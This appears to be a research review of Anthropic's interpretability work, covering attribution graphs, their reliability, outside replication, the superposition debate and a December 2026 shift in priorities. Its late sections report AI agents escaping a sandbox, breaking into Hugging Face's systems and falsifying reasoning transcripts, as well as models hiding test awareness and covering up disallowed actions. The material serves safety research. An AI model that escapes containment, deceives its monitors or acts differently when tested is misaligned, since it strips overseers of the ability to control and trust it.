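Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The published cases are all successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample," and even in these they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular example. They suspect, but don't claim, that similar mechanisms are more widespread.

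The one-quarter figure is the share of prompts, chosen by the researchers, for which they found the graph satisfying. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a satisfying graph could still be wrong in places, and what an unsatisfying graph showed could still be correct.

The team's study of poetry shows why the restriction to particular examples matters. They gave the model a line ending in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also tested a random sample of 25 poems by inserting features for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

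Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the transcoder lacked the right features for the rest or whether Claude doesn't always plan its rhymes. The 70% figure doesn't settle this, because it measures how Claude responds to a plan that the researchers inserted.

### How closely the replacement follows the original

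Ameisen and colleagues tried to measure the gap between the original model and its replacement more systematically, mostly using a small research model with 18 layers. Without error nodes or fixed attention, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match is probably better on ordinary text. But the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher reconstruction error, 21.7% compared with about 11.5% for the small model.

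The team also checked whether the graphs predict the effect of removing a feature. Across 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. That is fairly high, although the automatic agreement described above may account for some of it.

A broader test was less encouraging. The researchers made the same change in the small model and in its corrected replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Over more layers the errors compounded, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's nearby effects than for long chains of influence.

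Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reproduced the model's activity more accurately. The team calls the underlying problem mechanistic unfaithfulness, meaning that a replacement can give the right outputs by different steps than the original model. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways, and demonstrates the problem in a toy model. One reason to expect the problem is that transcoders are trained with a penalty on feature activity. If a combination of inputs is very common, a transcoder may reduce feature activity by using one feature to recognize the whole combination, even if the original model handles each part separately.

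### Where the graphs fail

The method often misses what matters because it takes attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because it drew on information from option B, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like this. They proposed dividing the attention between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. Hundreds of features are active at each token, so there can be tens of thousands of pairs. The team published a method based on this idea later in 2025.

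Reconstruction errors can hide the computation too. The researchers scrambled the letters in a request for malware, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter.

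A graph normally includes only active features, which makes it hard to explain why a model did not do something. The team found the mechanism for declining to answer by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with the same question about "Michael Batkin", a name the model didn't know. Without a suitable comparison, researchers would have to guess which of millions of inactive features were important.

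Even a fairly complete graph can be too complicated to understand. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. The team had not scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens. Features can also be narrower than the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

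The labels on features are another source of error. The researchers could check arithmetic features on every sum of two numbers below 100, and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given from text examples alone. For example, they had labeled one feature as being for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect the problem to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where no such check exists.

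These failures limit what a safety audit could show by finding nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues see "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss a computation important for safety, and they say such a result would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Are discoveries the best test of a method?

Lindsey and colleagues report all these measurements, but they believe that qualitative investigations are ultimately the best way to judge a method's value. They compare their tools to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. The team had earlier defended qualitative research as support for individual findings, and here they extend that defense to the choice of methods.

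The most serious objection is that successes alone can't show how reliable a method is. If researchers try many prompts and publish only the ones that make a good story, even a poor method may look impressive. A readable circuit may also be wrong. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that pruning can produce circuits that were not present in the original model. That work concerns a different kind of network and method, but the attribution graphs also depend on pruning and on human judgments about what makes sense. Neel Nanda, who had replicated some of the team's 2023 results, argues in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* for grounding interpretability research in proxy tasks that researchers can test empirically and that bear on safety problems in current models.

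The team's best argument for its method is that it finds things nobody thought to look for. The researchers expected the model to improvise its rhymes, but found that it planned them. They also found that the model with the hidden goal represented that goal all the time, when they had expected it to do so only when the goal was relevant. Researchers who already have a hypothesis can often test it with a simpler tool, such as a linear probe, but the team expects that coming up with the hypothesis will often be harder. The team also says that when the method works, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting follow-up experiments.

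This is a good reason to value the method as a source of hypotheses, and the interventions on the original model address part of the objection. The Sacramento result, for example, doesn't depend on how many other prompts failed. But a researcher choosing between methods also needs to know how often each one works and what it misses, which a collection of successes can't show. Ameisen and colleagues themselves used numerical scores to compare cross-layer transcoders with the alternatives, and found the scores a useful guide.

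The claim that the graphs reveal more than researchers would have guessed also needs a comparison. Researchers could give two groups the same puzzling behavior to explain, let only one group use attribution graphs, and then test both groups' explanations. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not register their hypotheses in advance or run a blinded comparison, and they call their own verdict subjective.

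## What have outsiders checked, and what has the team revised?

Anyone can browse much of the data behind the team's papers. Bricken and colleagues published an online browser for the features of their one-layer model, which shows the texts that activate each feature and the output tokens it promotes. Templeton and colleagues published a similar browser for some of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, and the 2025 papers include interactive attribution graphs. Readers can use these tools to dispute a feature's label or notice that the feature also activates on text the label doesn't cover.

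Outsiders can't rerun the experiments on Claude because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, or the autoencoders and transcoders it trained on Claude's activity. They can ask Claude for the capital of the state Dallas is in, but they can't read the activity behind the answer, draw a graph for a new prompt, or swap the Texas features for California ones.

Outsiders can repeat the method on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. If the method works there, that is evidence it can find real mechanisms, but not that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question in two steps. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since the other model might work differently or have worse transcoders.

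### Circuit tracing on open models

On May 29, 2025, two months after the circuit papers, Anthropic made such repeats much easier by releasing a free software library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in the Anthropic Fellows program, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. A separate organization, Decode Research, added the library to Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features.

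Visitors to Neuronpedia can type in a prompt, get a graph, label its nodes and share it. They can also test a graph by changing a feature's value and seeing how the model's output changes.

The release included examples from two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. For Gemma, the library used transcoders trained by the Gemma Scope project rather than by the Anthropic team. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a paper about the library, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

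The first people to apply the library were close to the original team. Anthropic had already used it to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in the two small models, and it invited others to look for circuits in further graphs that it had published but not yet analyzed. In August 2025, researchers from several organizations published a joint review, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. They included Lindsey and Ameisen, as well as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire, according to Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a catalog of work in the field. The review therefore involved rival organizations, but it was not an independent check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was not independent either, since three of its many authors are from Anthropic.

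In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire also tried the method separately on a mechanism that researchers already understood, which let Goodfire compare the graph with a known answer. The Anthropic team had no such answer for Claude. Comparisons with untrained networks, like those that Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) discuss in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, don't require access to Claude either.

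### The J++ lens

The team has continued to share tools. Earlier in 2026 it introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each number at one point in a network would change each number further on. It depends on the input, so the J-lens takes an average over many token positions:

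$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_\ell^{(i)}$$

Here $J_\ell^{(i)}$ is the Jacobian for layer $\ell$ at position $i$. The trouble is that some positions are very noisy and corrupt the average. In the October 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, which came out of another Fellows project. It sorts a layer's activity into clusters, fits a Jacobian $J_{\ell,c}$ to each cluster $c$, and combines them with learned weights $w_c$:

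$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_c w_c\,J_{\ell,c}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens and computes the Jacobians differently, using a method from a variant called the R-lens. In the developers' tests, it was more reliable than either earlier lens at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

These results come with the usual request to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. But the developers released their code, the finished lenses, and an interactive demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Outsiders can therefore check this work directly, which they can't do with the Claude case studies.

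### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Outside researchers have also questioned whether Anthropic's team was pursuing the right goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. They say they now try to solve problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well, choosing problems that suit their skills and measuring their progress empirically. The DeepMind team had earlier reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

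One of their reasons, which Henry (2026) quotes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours." These behaviors involve large models that act as agents in complex environments and write out long chains of reasoning. Anthropic's circuit work had the same problem, because an agent can produce far more text in a single task than the team's graphs could cover.

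Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* takes its motivating example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did surprisingly well in Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, which raised the question of whether it behaved well because it recognized the tests. Lindsey's team steered the model to suppress its awareness of being tested. The example fits the case for pragmatic interpretability, since steering one concept doesn't require a full explanation of the model. It also suggests that part of Anthropic's team was already working this way.

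Nanda and colleagues believe the pragmatic approach has already proved more promising. This is a judgment about where effort is most productive, and it doesn't make any of Anthropic's findings false. It still deserves some weight, because Nanda had replicated the 2023 results and knew the methods well.

### Was superposition a misreading?

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, challenges the evidence itself. In 2019, Cammarata worked with Olah to find a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 that appears to spread a car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-authored, presented the circuit as superposition. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread it.

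If the network were storing the car signal in that combination of dog neurons, some later neuron should read it back out. Cammarata says that none does, and that the dog neurons' response to cars is ordinary generalization. *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. The pattern in the weights was real, so if Cammarata is right, the mistake was in the explanation, and the signal of structure can't rule out mistakes of that kind.

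Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, because the small versions would then have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

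This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The evidence on language models is less settled. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, around 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Adam Jermyn could not interpret the median neuron, but he was studying a tiny one-layer model with older tools, so the two results don't directly conflict.

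The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, meaning that a neuron comes to detect more things related to what it already detects. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with such choices and with how far one looks into weak activations, and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

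### Testing the claim about neurons

In November, Goodfire followed with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized blocks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

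That accuracy is for telling such passages from random text, a fairly easy test. The Anthropic team's 2024 test used two nearly identical sentences, and a description can pass the first kind of test but fail the second. In a harder test in the Goodfire paper, a model used a neuron's description to simulate its activity token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Replacing the real activity with the simulated activity undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

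inneratom-ai (2026) soon checked the sparsity result in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also reports that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes an always-on block that Goodfire had left untouched.

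These measurements cover how many neurons matter, but don't test whether each has one main function. They do show why features might be useful even if neurons are readable. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had only a few hundred active features per token, and a researcher can read that many labels much more easily than 286,000. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the transcoder leaves out part of the computation.

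The nearest thing to a response from Anthropic partly supports Cammarata's view. It is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on November 23. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in an open Llama model fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John".

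Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that context usually determines which meaning applies, but a neuron could still mean one thing in one text and something unrelated in another, as Bricken and colleagues described. In a companion post, they found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

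In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to laboratories' models whose architectures are not public, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. This uncertainty limits Cammarata's critics and supporters, as it does everyone else outside the big laboratories. If Cammarata is right about Claude too, sparse autoencoders were a workaround for a problem that mostly didn't exist. The best intervention results, such as the swap of Texas features for California ones, would still hold however readable Claude's neurons are.

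### The December 2026 update

The team announced a change of direction on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically pursued a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved toward research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize, now at different levels of abstraction.

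Lindsey starts with what safety work needs today. Researchers can monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, but this works less well if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of an earlier model. Models have also attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. People investigating these incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

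An incident at OpenAI shows the problem with relying on written records. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry notes that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. One of the investigating groups, METR, found that the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity. However, the incident is also evidence that the simpler method of monitoring written reasoning still works when people use it. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

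Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Natural language autoencoders are one way to do this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn its activity $\mathbf{h}$ into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone:

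$$\mathbf{h} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat{\mathbf{h}}$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ close to $\mathbf{h}$. It does not explicitly reward readable or true descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. They also released their training code and trained versions for several open models.

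The team tested this tool on an automated benchmark, which it had not done with attribution graphs. AI agents had to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than the baselines. The team's 2025 study of a model with a hidden goal had no such comparison.

Natural language autoencoders lack some of what Olah wanted in 2023, when the plan was to settle disputed claims by going back to small circuits, without having to trust another AI. Their descriptions come from a trained copy of the model under investigation, and can be fluent but wrong. Lindsey says methods that inspect a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, though they can already help find problems that monitoring its outputs may miss.

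The update could be an admission that the old aim was too hard, which would fit the team's own estimate of what finding every feature would require and the modest success rate of its attribution graphs. It could also mean that safety needs became more urgent, if we take Lindsey's first reason at face value.

Both are probably right. If the team had been close to a complete account of Claude, the recent incidents would have been a reason to finish it, since such an account would have answered many of the investigators' questions. The team chose other work, which suggests it did not expect to finish soon. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the timing, because the team had described most of these obstacles by 2024 and carried on for at least another year.
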